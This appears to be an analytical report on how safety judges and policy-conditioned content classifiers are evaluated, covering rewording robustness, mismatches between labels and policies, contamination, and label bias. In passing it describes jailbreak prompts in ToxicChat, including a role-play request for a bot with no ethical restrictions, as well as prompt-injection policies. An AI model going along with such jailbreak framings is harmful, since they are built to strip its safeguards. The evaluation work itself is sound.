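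A language model then rewrote the policy in three ways that should preserve its meaning: changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms, and moving exceptions to the front. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including the strength of the obligation, the exceptions, and the default verdict when the evidence is unclear. The team called a rewrite "certified-equivalent" only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% of the rewrites passed, and the model redid the rest until they passed.

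Even so, some of these rewrites are debatable. In one example, "private information" becomes "confidential data" and "authorization" becomes "consent". These terms can differ in privacy law, so some of the changed verdicts may be correct under a slightly different rule. Anyone who runs this test on a content policy should have the policy's owner approve the rewrites, because the owner knows which distinctions matter.

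Judges also change their verdicts when nothing has changed, even at a temperature setting of zero, which is supposed to minimise randomness. Weng and colleagues therefore ran every judge three times on the original policy and counted how often two runs disagreed. One odd verdict in three means that two of the three possible pairs disagree. They subtracted this rerun noise from the share of verdicts that changed after a rewrite:

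excess flip rate = flip rate after the rewrite − flip rate between identical reruns

The correction makes a large difference for GPT-5.4-mini. Each equivalent rewrite changed 6% to 10% of its verdicts, but identical reruns disagreed 6.8% of the time, so the average excess was only 1.1 points and not statistically significant. The correction may be slightly too large, because the team used the majority of the three runs as the original verdict, and a majority varies less than a single run. For example, if a judge gives its less common verdict in 10% of runs, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, but a single run disagrees with a majority of three only about 12% of the time.

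The team also wrote a strict and a lenient policy covering the same six subjects. The strict policy uses phrases such as "no exceptions" and makes "unsafe" the default in doubtful cases, while the lenient one leans toward "safe". Many verdicts should change when one policy replaces the other.

| Judge | Rerun noise | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Verdicts changed, strict to lenient |
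|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Among the four smaller judges, the real policy shift changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts. The paper's headline figure for equivalent rewrites is an excess of up to 9.1% over rerun noise, which comes from moving the exceptions. Gemini 3 Flash had a higher excess, 10.4%, when only the sentence structure changed. It also returned many unreadable answers after rewrites, and counting these as changed verdicts would raise its average excess from 7.6% to 26.6%.

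One such flip occurred in the study's copyright case, where an agent had republished public-health material on a blog and the human label was "safe". DeepSeek-V3.2's verdict matched the label in all three runs under the original policy, and matched it again when the policy was in the passive voice. When the policy was reworded with synonyms, and when its exceptions were moved to the front, the verdict flipped, and the reason given was that the agent had not verified its authorisation to use the material.

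The figures from Weng and colleagues suggest that judges respond mainly to what the policy means, although its wording still affects enough verdicts to matter in a close comparison. Even with rerun noise included, the strict-to-lenient shift changed at least three times as many verdicts as the most disruptive equivalent rewrite did for the same judge. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that judges respond to real shifts and to mere rewording with comparable strength.

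### Did the right verdicts change?

Nearly all the verdicts that changed between the strict and the lenient policy went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. Only one of the 398 changes by the four smaller judges went the other way. But a judge that reacts only to the policy's tone would also pass this test. The study doesn't compare the verdicts under each policy with golden labels for that policy.

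The labels in ASSEBench allow a rough check. Its makers labelled each record twice, once under a strict standard and once under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a record "ambiguous" if the two labels differ and "clear" if they agree. An ambiguous record is much like a policy flip, so when the policy changes, a judge should change its verdict on ambiguous records and keep it on clear ones. The judges changed their verdicts on 34% to 78% of the ambiguous records, but also on 30% to 68% of the clear ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its verdict on 78% of ambiguous records and 68% of clear ones, so the distinction made little difference. Weng and colleagues' two policies may differ more than the two labelling standards do, in which case some of the changes on clear records would be correct. Otherwise, these judges resemble the second classifier in the worked example, which flags fewer posts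 under a lenient policy but doesn't choose the right ones.

The study uses the same division to test whether rewording mainly affects hard cases, where some instability is understandable. It classes a flip as unreasonable if the record was clear and the rewrite was equivalent, and as explainable if the record was ambiguous or the rewrite deliberately changed the policy's emphasis. It reports that 18% to 43% of all flips were unreasonable. The study treats this range as an upper bound because some of the equivalent rewrites move an exception, which may make one obligation more prominent. Without those rewrites, the range is 15% to 34%.

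These percentages are shares of the flips, not of all verdicts, and they depend on the mix of items. For two of the smaller judges, two thirds of the records in this analysis were clear, and three of the five kinds of rewrite were equivalent. If flips had fallen at random, 2/3 × 3/5, or 40%, would have counted as unreasonable. The excess flip rate on clear records alone is more informative. It was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 6.5% for Gemini 3 Flash when unreadable answers are left out, and all four are statistically significant. For the first three, the rates on ambiguous records were within about one percentage point of these, so rewording affected clear records about as often as ambiguous ones.

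The study rates the frontier judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, "fragile" because 31% of its flips count as unreasonable, but this result also needs careful interpretation. The judge's verdicts changed no more often after equivalent rewrites than between identical reruns, and every verdict that changed when the policy went from strict to lenient changed in the expected direction. If rewording caused no extra flips, the unreasonable ones are probably mostly rerun noise that happened to fall on clear records. A judge that gives inconsistent verdicts 6% of the time is still a concern, but an adopter could reduce the problem by taking the majority verdict of several runs, which would not help with a judge that consistently misapplies one wording.

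### From safety judges to content classifiers

The same method works for content classifiers with almost no change, since they also take a policy and return a verdict, but the judges' results are a much weaker guide to how classifiers will behave. The judges were general-purpose models following a prompt, while developers train models such as CoPE-A and gpt-oss-safeguard specifically to apply policies. This training could make a classifier's verdicts more consistent, especially if the training policies vary in wording, or it could make the classifier depend on the format it was trained on. The judges also read long records of an agent's actions. Rewording the policy may shift a judge's attention to a different step in such a record, and this kind of shift is less likely with a short post.

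Results for one policy also don't seem to predict results for another. When the team repeated the test with a second base policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the lowest excess flip rate of the four smaller judges to the highest. The judges also tended to flip on different records. A developer's finding that its classifier is robust to rewording is therefore weak evidence that the classifier will be robust under an adopter's policy, and the adopter has to repeat the test with its own text.

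Adopters should include the policy document's header in that test. Adding irrelevant details such as a version number and a review date changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe". These figures include verdicts that change when the same input is rerun, so the real effect is smaller for some judges, but removing such details from the classifier's input has no downside.

### Why one test is not enough

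A policy-blind classifier passes the rewording test perfectly, because rewording a policy it ignores can't change its verdicts. In the worked example, it would change none of its 100 verdicts after a rewrite, but it would also get none of the 30 flip pairs right. A classifier that chose verdicts by coin toss would also have an excess flip rate of about zero, since its verdicts would change as often between identical runs as after a rewrite. A low excess flip rate is therefore a good sign only if the classifier also gets most flip pairs right and rarely changes its verdict on identical inputs.

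A classifier that is sensitive to wording may get some flip pairs right by accident, because swapping a strict policy for a lenient one changes the wording as well as the meaning. Suppose it gets 27 of the 30 pairs right, but equivalent rewrites change its verdict on nine of the 100 posts, and rerunning the same wording changes none. If those nine posts are spread evenly, about three of the 30 pairs use posts on which rewording alone could have changed the verdict. The evaluator can find these pairs by running them with equivalent rewrites of both policies, and count a pair as right only if both verdicts stay correct under every wording.

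## Testing on external datasets

An external test set removes the worry that a developer chose content or labels that favor its own classifier. But Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that most public datasets don't include the policy used to label them. The tester therefore has to supply one, and a classifier that follows it correctly can still lose points if the labels were based on a different policy.

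### When the policy and the labels follow different rules

Suppose labellers marked 70 of 1,000 chatbot prompts as toxic. The tester's policy prohibits 60 of those 70, along with 15 prompts that the labellers allowed. Against the labels, a classifier that follows this policy perfectly has 60 true positives, 15 false positives and 10 false negatives, for an F1 of 83%. It could score higher only by departing from the policy, for example if it had learned the labellers' habits from similar data.

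The problem is worse when violations are rare. In this example the policy and the labels disagree on only 25 items in 1,000. If the labellers had marked 500 prompts as toxic and the number of disagreements were the same, the perfect classifier would have an F1 of 97.5%.

Developers noticed the effect before policy-conditioned classifiers existed. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared OpenAI's moderation model with Perspective, Jigsaw's comment-moderation service, by area under the precision-recall curve. OpenAI's model scored higher on hate in texts labelled under OpenAI's own taxonomy (0.797 to 0.691). Perspective scored higher on toxicity in Jigsaw's comment dataset (0.977 to 0.930), although OpenAI had trained its model on other comments from the same collection. Markov and colleagues found neither result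 surprising. The more informative comparisons used hate-speech datasets that neither company had made, and OpenAI's model scored higher on TweetEval (0.647 to 0.596) and Stormfront (0.905 to 0.875).

A tester can estimate the mismatch by having people apply the supplied policy to some of the items and comparing their verdicts with the golden labels. A random sample of 200 prompts from the example would contain only about 14 toxic ones, so it is better to draw from items labelled as violations and items that the classifier flagged. OpenAI's auditors checked their annotators' work in a similar way. For each category, they took ten texts that annotators had labelled undesired and ten to which the model gave a probability above 50%.

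### OpenAI's 2022 moderation set

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on two public datasets. It had released one of them itself on 10 August 2022, with a new version of its moderation service, according to OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022). This dataset contains 1,680 texts from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from language models.

The labels follow OpenAI's taxonomy, which has five main categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and three more for the most severe sexual, hateful and violent content. The annotators worked for outside vendors and followed detailed written instructions. Staff met with them regularly to settle borderline cases, then added examples and clearer definitions to the instructions.

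Some texts lack a label for some categories. OpenAI explains in the dataset notes that a missing label means the correct answer is unknown. Suppose a text is labelled "no" for seven categories and has no label for harassment. A tester who needs a single verdict has to drop the text or assume it is allowed, and that assumption can turn a correct flag into a false positive. OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't explain how the company handled such texts.

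Markov and colleagues used their current moderation model's scores to choose which of their customers' texts to label for training, picking those it scored as likely violations or was unsure about. About 40% of these texts broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of randomly chosen ones. The dataset they released contains no customer data, and it is unclear whether they also used scores to choose its texts. If they did, the dataset would under-represent violations that the older model confidently missed, and a newer model that misses the same violations would look better than it should.

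OpenAI used its current internal safety policies for this test and adapted one of them to account for changes since 2022. The mismatch between policy and labels is therefore probably smaller than on an outsider's dataset. But the labels aren't independent of the developer, and a company's rules can change in three years. For example, the 2022 taxonomy classifies "I will kill you" as violence, with a note that the sentence might be acceptable in fiction. A later policy with an exception for fiction would reverse the correct label for some texts.

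OpenAI has also used this dataset repeatedly. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* gives results on it for a moderation model from September 2024. Even if nobody trains on a test set, a company that repeatedly evaluates models on it may come to prefer methods that happen to score well on it.

### ToxicChat

ToxicChat is independent of OpenAI in most respects. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 prompts that people typed into the public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. They kept only the first message of each conversation. About 720 of the prompts (7.1%) are labelled toxic.

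Four of the researchers did the labelling. All four first labelled the same 720 prompts, with 96.1% agreement. If that is the average over pairs of annotators, it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.71. In the main round, two annotators labelled each prompt, and the team discussed every conflict until they agreed.

Lin and colleagues ran the first batch of 7,599 prompts through Perspective and labelled the 4,668 that scored below about 0.04 as non-toxic without reading them. In the trial, the same cut-off had missed 1 of 48 toxic prompts, but with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 11%. If a classifier correctly flags a toxic prompt mislabelled in this way, the test counts a false positive. The team avoided this by scoring models only on the prompts that people had labelled. OpenAI doesn't say whether it did the same, or whether it used the whole dataset or only the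 test half.

The team also used GPT-4 to look for toxic prompts among those that people had labelled non-toxic. This step could only add toxic labels, and only to prompts that an OpenAI model had flagged, so even this external set is not completely independent of OpenAI.

The labelling rules are harder to reconstruct than the procedure. Lin and colleagues refer to definitions from a 2019 competition on detecting offensive language, and describe toxicity as including offensiveness, sexism, hateful speech and some other undesired content. They also count any "jailbreaking" prompt as toxic, meaning one that tries to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules. For example, one user asked the chatbot to play "Peebo", a fictional bot with no ethical restrictions. An ordinary content policy would allow this request because it contains no hate, sex or violence.

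Jailbreaks make up 1.75% of the prompts and about a quarter of the toxic ones. A classifier that got every other prompt right but allowed all the jailbreaks would have 100% precision, 75% recall and an F1 of 86%. OpenAI hasn't published the short hand-written prompt it used as the policy, so readers can't tell whether that prompt included an instruction to flag jailbreaks.

### The scores

The table gives OpenAI's results on both public sets, next to the internal scores from the same report:

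| Model | Internal test (multi-policy accuracy) | 2022 set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

On all three tests, each safeguard model beats the gpt-oss model it was made from. This is good evidence that the extra training helped, since the result holds across three sets of policies and two sources of labels.

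The position of gpt-5-thinking is less stable. It trails gpt-oss-safeguard-120b by 3.1 points on both the internal test and the 2022 set, but leads it by 1.7 on ToxicChat. OpenAI labelled the first two sets, while other researchers labelled ToxicChat. One would expect this pattern if the safeguard models had learned OpenAI's interpretation of its own policies as well as how to apply policies in general.

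There are other explanations. A short prompt leaves more to the model's own judgement than a detailed policy does, and a large general-purpose model may be better at guessing what a few researchers meant by "toxic". The ToxicChat lead could also be due to chance. If OpenAI used the test half, which has about 360 toxic prompts, an F1 near 80% has a margin of error of roughly three points.

The three best models have F1 scores within 0.1 points of each other on the 2022 set, although their internal scores differ by up to 8.6 points, so we can't use this set to rank them. They may be equally good at this task, or all three may have reached the limit set by wrong labels and by differences between the 2022 taxonomy and the current policies. In the second case, a better classifier would also score about 83%. Having people relabel a sample under the supplied policies would help to distinguish these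 explanations.

### Why the lead is smaller on the public sets

gpt-oss-safeguard-120b leads gpt-oss-120b by 13.8 points on the internal test, but by only 2.5 points on the 2022 set and 2.6 on ToxicChat. A sceptic might conclude that OpenAI's internal labels favour the model it trained for the task.

However, multi-policy accuracy magnifies small differences. If each input had 13 policies and errors were independent, two classifiers with per-policy accuracies of 94.2% and 91.7%, a gap of 2.5 points, would have multi-policy accuracies of about 46% and 32%, almost exactly the internal scores. The gap between the same two classifiers could therefore be small in per-policy accuracy and large in multi-policy accuracy, even if the labels were equally fair.

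The illustration compares accuracy with F1, which is reasonable only if about half the items are violations. Comparing the share of errors that the extra training removed is fairer. For the public sets, this share can be estimated from F1, because 100% minus F1 is proportional to the number of errors if wrongful flags and missed violations are equally common. For the internal test, it can be estimated by converting exact match to accuracy per policy. The result depends only slightly on the number of policies:

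| Estimated reduction in errors | Internal test (two or more policies) | 2022 set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, compared with gpt-oss-120b | 26% to 31% | 13% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, compared with gpt-oss-20b | 22% to 27% | 20% | 17% |

Most of the apparent shrinkage disappears for the smaller model, but the larger model's internal improvement is still more than twice as big as its public ones. Favourable labels could explain the remaining gap, but so could a mismatch between policy and labels on the public sets, which causes errors that neither model can avoid. If mismatched labels lowered both models' F1 on ToxicChat by 12 points, other errors would account for only 8.7 of the 20.7 points that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b lost, compared with 11.3 points for gpt-oss-120b. That would be a 23% reduction, close to the internal figure.

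These estimates also assume independent errors on the internal test, so the smaller public leads are weak evidence of favourable labels.

### How much the supplied policy matters

The effect of the policy text can be measured directly by keeping the model fixed and changing the policy. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, did this on OpenAI's 2022 set. Their aim was to test Deep Policy Research (DPR), a program that starts from a one-sentence definition, searches the web, extracts rules from the pages it finds, and organises them into a policy. Two small general-purpose models then read the policy and judged the texts. The researchers scored each of the five main categories separately, using the texts that violated it and the safe texts, and averaged the F1 scores:

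| What the model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's one-sentence definition | 75.2% | 81.0% |
| Six labelled examples | 70.7% | 74.1% |
| Policy drafted by OpenAI's Deep Research agent | 77.6% | 80.0% |
| Policy drafted by DPR | 79.2% | 83.1% |

The average score varied by 4.0 points for Llama and 3.1 for Qwen depending on which of the three written policies was used. The scores of the six models in OpenAI's test on this dataset span 4.2 points. The two tests are scored differently, and small models may depend more on detailed instructions, but the policy text can evidently matter about as much as the choice of model.

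Scores on individual categories changed more. Qwen's F1 on harassment was 67.0% with the definition and 78.1% with the Deep Research policy. The same policy lowered Llama's F1 on sexual content from 91.6% to 82.8%. No single text was best for every category and model, so a tester who tries several policies and reports the best score for each model will overstate how well the models perform.

A policy can raise the score without being closer to the labellers' rules. According to one DPR rule, violent messages may contain harmless-looking idioms that desensitise people to violence. The web page behind the rule gives "kill two birds with one stone" as an example. OpenAI's annotators surely didn't label that phrase as violence, yet Llama's F1 on violence rose from 65.8% to 71.7% with the DPR policy. Other rules in the same document may have helped, or the longer text may have made the model flag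 more.

Wu and colleagues also ran a test in which the real policy was available. The advertising company Taboola had a set of online advertisements, each with text and a thumbnail image, and an expert-written policy for judging them. GPT-4o judged the advertisements with the whole policy, and then with one section removed or replaced. These are the F1 scores for the four sections they tested:

| Text of the section | Finance claims | Offensive | Exploitative | Misrepresentative |
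|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 50.0% | 71.4% | 79.3% | 71.4% |
| One-sentence summary | 55.3% | 67.9% | 83.9% | 70.1% |
| Drafted by DPR | 59.7% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 72.7% |
| Written by experts | 83.3% | 89.3% | 92.0% | 74.0% |

On finance claims, the model scored 24 points higher with the expert-written section than with a careful guess at what such a section might contain. If the company had published the advertisements and labels without the policy, an outside tester would probably have measured an F1 of about 60% and blamed the model. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to company-specific language about compliance and disclaimers. Their illustrative examples of human-written rules for other sections include some that no tester could infer from a category name, such as bans on marijuana leaves, close-ups of forced smiles that show teeth, and sensationalised stories about the Amish.

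By contrast, the guessed policy did almost as well as the original on exploitative advertisements. A substitute policy may therefore be adequate where public conventions are well established but badly misleading where the rules are specific to one organisation.

Strictness can also change a score, even when the classifier and the dataset's labels agree on subject matter. When Lin and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation service on ToxicChat in 2023, its yes-or-no verdicts had 84.3% precision but only 11.7% recall, for an F1 of 20.6%. Yet in the Llama Guard paper, Inan and colleagues reported an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.588 for OpenAI's service on the same dataset. An area that large requires fairly high precision at much higher recall. Unless the service had changed between the two tests, it could rank toxic prompts above harmless ones reasonably well, but its threshold was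 far too high for these labels.

A policy-conditioned classifier has no such threshold unless it returns a score, but the tester's wording of the policy can have a similar effect. An instruction such as "when in doubt, allow" can lower recall on items that the policy doesn't clearly settle. The tester should therefore finalize the wording before seeing any test scores, and try out alternatives on separate items. Wu and colleagues set aside only five examples per category for this. Publishing the full policy text takes little effort and lets others repeat the test with a different policy.

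### External sets that come with policies

Some research datasets avoid the problem by supplying a policy with each item. In POLY-GUARD, for example, each text is generated from a rule that also determines its label. A tester can give the classifier that rule, so the main remaining doubt is whether the text actually breaks it.

Kang and colleagues used GPT-4o to help extract, merge and rephrase the rules from official documents, so the rules do not always keep the original wording. A high score would be evidence that a classifier can apply these short restatements, which is easier than working from a bank's compliance manual or the text of a law.

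A dataset with policies tests policy following only if the classifier takes the policies as input. OpenAI's older text moderation service, which has a fixed list of categories, had an F1 of 0% in POLY-GUARD's finance and law domains, while the 3-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite Guardian reached 90.4% and 80.2%. The zeros show that the service doesn't cover these subjects, but they aren't evidence of how well a model would apply a finance rule if it received one.

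Policies that contradict ordinary safety rules make a harder test. CoSApien, a dataset from research on "controllable safety alignment" (CoSA), covers situations where the usual safety assumptions don't hold. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, give the examples of slurs in games and graphic descriptions in legal or film work. They also used DynaGuardrail, a dataset with four kinds of policy: general safety, bans on financial advice, bans on tax advice, and protection against prompt injection (text that tries to override a chatbot's instructions).

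The researchers, who work at the chip company NVIDIA, compared several models on these two datasets and on a group of standard safety benchmarks that includes ToxicChat and OpenAI's 2022 set. WildGuard is an existing safety classifier, and the other two models in this table are versions of Llama 3.1 8B that the NVIDIA team trained on WildGuard's data:

| Model | Standard benchmarks (F1) | DynaGuardrail (F1) | CoSA (F1) |
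|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 83.2% | 60.4% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, verdict only | 83.2% | 87.1% | 81.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning before the verdict | 84.1% | 87.6% | 88.2% |

WildGuard ties with the verdict-only model on the standard benchmarks but scores 27 points lower on DynaGuardrail. Some of that gap may arise because WildGuard's training didn't prepare it for policies in the prompt, but an adopter with its own policy would have the same problem. Reasoning added less than one point on the standard benchmarks and more than six on CoSA. A developer that reported only ToxicChat and the 2022 set could therefore miss large differences in how well models apply an adopter's own policy.

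NVIDIA used both datasets again in August 2026. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi et al., 2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter model that accepts text, images and a custom policy. Its average F1 over the two datasets was 85%, compared with 83% for the next-best model, Granite Guardian 3.3. Letting the model reason before answering left the average unchanged, but raised its F1 on CoSA's game scenario from 72% to 83% and lowered it on the film scenario from 86% to 73%. All the reported systems scored 100% on CoSA's language-learning scenario, so that scenario shows no difference between them.

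Singh and colleagues cite the DynaGuard paper by Hoover and colleagues as the source of DynaGuardrail, which would make these results an external test on DynaBench. The citation appears to be a mistake. The policy domains that Singh and colleagues list are safety, finance, tax and injection, which match the dataset that Sreedhar and colleagues credit to Neill and colleagues, whereas DynaBench covers 12 categories of business impact. Because the names are so similar, comparing published scores requires checking the dataset's size and categories as well as its name.

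### Contamination

Once a test set is public, its texts and labels can end up in training data. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, the 2022 set had been online for three years and ToxicChat for two. OpenAI doesn't say whether either was in the training data of the models it compared.

Training on related data changes what a score means, even when the training is disclosed. Lin and colleagues split ToxicChat at random into a training half and a test half. A small language model trained on the training half had an F1 of 72.1% on the test half. The same model had an F1 of 42.7% when trained on six other datasets combined, and 51.6% when trained on only the best of the six. Some of the advantage comes from seeing real chatbot prompts, and some from learning what ToxicChat's four annotators counted as toxic.

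The difference was largest for jailbreaks. The model trained on ToxicChat flagged 83.5% of them, and the model trained on the combined datasets flagged 5.1%. Users often copy jailbreaks from each other, so a random split may also have put near-identical prompts in both halves. A policy-conditioned classifier trained on this data could do well on the test half while relying little on the tester's policy, because it would already have learned the labellers' rules in training.

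An evaluator who suspects that a classifier has memorised public labels can write a policy that reverses some of them, then collect new items of similar difficulty and test both groups under that policy. If the classifier does clearly worse on the public items, the old labels are probably influencing it. New items are useful even without a reversed policy, but only if they are comparable to the public ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that safety classifiers were between 6.5 and 57.2 percentage points less accurate on new prompts than on public ones. However, there were only 145 new prompts, nearly all of them harmful and harder by design, so the gap can't be attributed to contamination alone.

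## Detecting labels that favour the developer's own system

Wrong golden labels that lower every classifier's score by about the same amount don't change the ranking. But labels based on a misreading of the policy can make a test unfair, because a classifier that misreads the policy in the same way gets credit for its mistakes, while one that reads it correctly loses points. This can favour the developer's own classifier even if nobody intended it.

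### The arithmetic of shared errors

Let e_M be the share of items on which a classifier departs from the intended reading, e_L the share on which the golden label does, and b the share on which both do. When there are only two possible verdicts, a classifier and a label that are both wrong must agree with each other. They therefore match on the items where both are right, which make up 1 − e_M − e_L + b of the set, and on the items where both are wrong, which make up b:

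measured agreement = 1 − e_M − e_L + 2b

Suppose the golden labels are wrong on 100 of 1,000 items, and two classifiers take the test:

| | Developer's classifier | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 150 | 100 |
| Wrong verdicts that match a wrong label | 80 | 10 |
| Wrong verdicts that the test counts as errors | 70 | 90 |
| Right verdicts that the test counts as errors | 20 | 90 |
| True accuracy | 85% | 90% |
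| Measured accuracy | 91% | 82% |

The rival is five points more accurate but scores nine points lower. Its errors are independent of the labels' errors, so both are wrong on only 1% of the items (10% of 10%). If the errors of the developer's classifier were also independent of the labels' errors, it would score only 78%.

Measured accuracy minus true accuracy is 2b − e_L, where e_L is the fraction of labels that are wrong and b is the fraction of items that both the label and the classifier get wrong. Measured accuracy is therefore too high when the classifier shares more than half of the label errors, and too low when it shares fewer. Wrong labels can change one classifier's accuracy by at most e_L, and the gap between two classifiers by at most 2e_L. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a lead of more than ten points must be at least partly real, but a lead of four points could come entirely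 from the labels. These limits apply to accuracy, but F1 can change by more when violations are rare.

Published scores don't reveal b, because they give only the measured agreement. Somebody has to relabel a sample to estimate it.

### How labels come to favour one system

When the same people write the policies, the training labels and the test labels, they bring the same habits to all three. Suppose a team always excuses insults that are obviously jokes, although its policy doesn't mention humour. The classifier learns this habit from the training labels and scores higher on the test set for repeating it. Held-out posts and held-out policies don't reveal the problem, because the team labels posts with the same habit under every new policy it writes.

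Using the same model to label both training and test data also favours the developer's own system, and the model's misreadings may be more consistent than a person's and so easier to learn. Chakrabarti and colleagues used SafetyKit, a GPT-4 tool, for most of CoPE-A's labels. GPT-4o, a competitor from the same company as GPT-4, may share some of GPT-4's misreadings, in which case the labels would favour both CoPE-A and GPT-4o over models such as ShieldGemma.

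Developers can also introduce bias by revising labels after they have seen their classifier's errors. In the example above, the developer's classifier disagrees with 90 labels. If staff review those 90 items and judge them all correctly, they fix 20 wrong labels and the measured accuracy rises from 91% to 93%. The true accuracy is still 85%, but the review misses the 80 errors that the classifier shares with the labels. If staff fix the 20 wrong labels but also wrongly accept the classifier's output on 20 of the other 70 items, its measured accuracy rises to 95%, while the rival still scores about 82%.

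The wording of the test policies can suit one system better than another. Zentropi offers customers tools that optimise a policy for CoPE, and it advises anyone moving from CoPE-A to CoPE-B to optimise again because the best phrasing may have changed. Wording that suits one of the company's models may not suit the next, so it may well not suit a competitor's. Tuning a policy for CoPE benefits an adopter, but a comparison is fair only if the tester also tunes the wording for the rivals, using items outside the test set.

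An unsuitable prompt can also lower a rival model's score, even if every label is right. Two teams ran the same small model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, on DynaBench. Feng and colleagues measured an F1 of 3.7%, while Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, measured 70.4%. The gap most likely comes from how the teams presented the policy or converted the model's answers into verdicts. Feng and colleagues gave the model the policy as background but kept its built-in harm categories. Even 70.4% is only a few points above the 66% that a program would get by flagging every dialogue. Both teams built their own classifiers by further training Qwen3Guard models, so a low score for the original model makes the extra training look more effective.

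### CoPE-A on an outside dataset

The CoPE results are a useful case because Zentropi has published scores on its own labels, on an outside dataset, and on a relabelled test set. The *CoPE-A* card gives these F1 scores for hate speech:

| Model | Zentropi's internal set | Ethos |
|---|---|---|
| CoPE-A | 91% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 84% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 80% | 82% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 74% | 83% |
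| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 74% |

CoPE-A leads GPT-4o by four points on the internal set and ties with it on Ethos. Its lead over Llama Guard 3 shrinks even more, from 17 points to one. Internal labels that favoured CoPE-A would produce this pattern. The results for OpenAI's safeguard models show a milder version of it. The larger safeguard model beats gpt-5-thinking on OpenAI's own sets but trails it on ToxicChat.

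The pattern would also appear if CoPE-A were really better at following policies. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma have built-in definitions of hate speech, so they should do badly on the most permissive and the strictest of Zentropi's internal policies. Ethos applies one fairly conventional idea of hate speech to every post, so it barely tests whether CoPE-A can follow an unusual policy. The card gives neither the number of items nor confidence intervals, so the four-point lead over GPT-4o may also be partly due to chance.

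Chakrabarti and colleagues take the tie on Ethos as a sign that CoPE-A generalises well to an unfamiliar policy, which is reasonable given that it is much smaller than GPT-4o. But any claim that CoPE-A is more accurate than GPT-4o rests entirely on the internal sets. More external results would help. The team writes that it tested seven areas and used third-party data for toxicity as well as hate speech, but its results tables cover only five areas and include only one external set, Ethos.

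### CoPE-A on relabelled data

In May 2026, Zentropi published new scores for CoPE-A on the relabelled test set:

| Topic | First card: precision / recall / F1 | 2026: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% / 93% / 91% | 71% / 94% / 81% |
| Toxicity | 93% / 87% / 90% | 67% / 91% / 77% |
| Sexual content | 96% / 83% / 89% | 98% / 93% / 95% |
| Self-harm | 83% / 93% / 88% | 93% / 89% / 91% |
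| Harassment | 69% / 78% / 73% | 60% / 88% / 71% |

Precision fell by 18 points on hate speech and 26 points on toxicity, while recall barely changed. The old labels may have shared CoPE-A's tendency to flag too much, and relabelling may have exposed these errors. But this explanation assumes that only the labels changed, and Zentropi doesn't state whether the posts and policies stayed the same.

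The published scores allow a partial check. ShieldGemma-9B is the only other model with scores in both cards. If the posts, the policies and a model's verdicts are all unchanged, the model flags the same number of posts in both tests, and

golden violations = posts flagged × precision / recall

The ratio of violations in the new labels to violations in the old ones must then be the same whichever model's scores are used to calculate it. For hate speech, the ratio is (71/94) / (89/93), or 0.79, using CoPE-A's scores and (56/98) / (68/98), or 0.82, using ShieldGemma's.

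| Topic | Ratio from CoPE-A's scores | Ratio from ShieldGemma's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Sexual content | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Self-harm | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| Harassment | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Rounding in the published percentages can explain the small differences for hate speech and sexual content, but not the larger ones for self-harm and harassment. Relabelling alone can't explain those larger differences, so Zentropi must have changed some posts or policies for those two topics, or run at least one of the models differently. The hate-speech scores are compatible with relabelling alone, in which case about a fifth fewer posts are labelled as violations. But Zentropi probably prepared all the topics the same way, so it is safer to treat the two cards as reporting different tests. Toxicity, where CoPE-A's F1 fell most, can't be checked because the first card has no ShieldGemma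 score for it.

ShieldGemma's scores also weaken the case that the old hate-speech labels favoured CoPE-A. ShieldGemma's F1 fell from 80% to 71% after relabelling, so CoPE-A's lead over it barely changed, from 11 points to 10. If the old labels had shared errors with CoPE-A in particular, relabelling should have reduced that lead by more.

### Two readings of the toxicity scores

CoPE-B has its largest lead over its rivals on toxicity:

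| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
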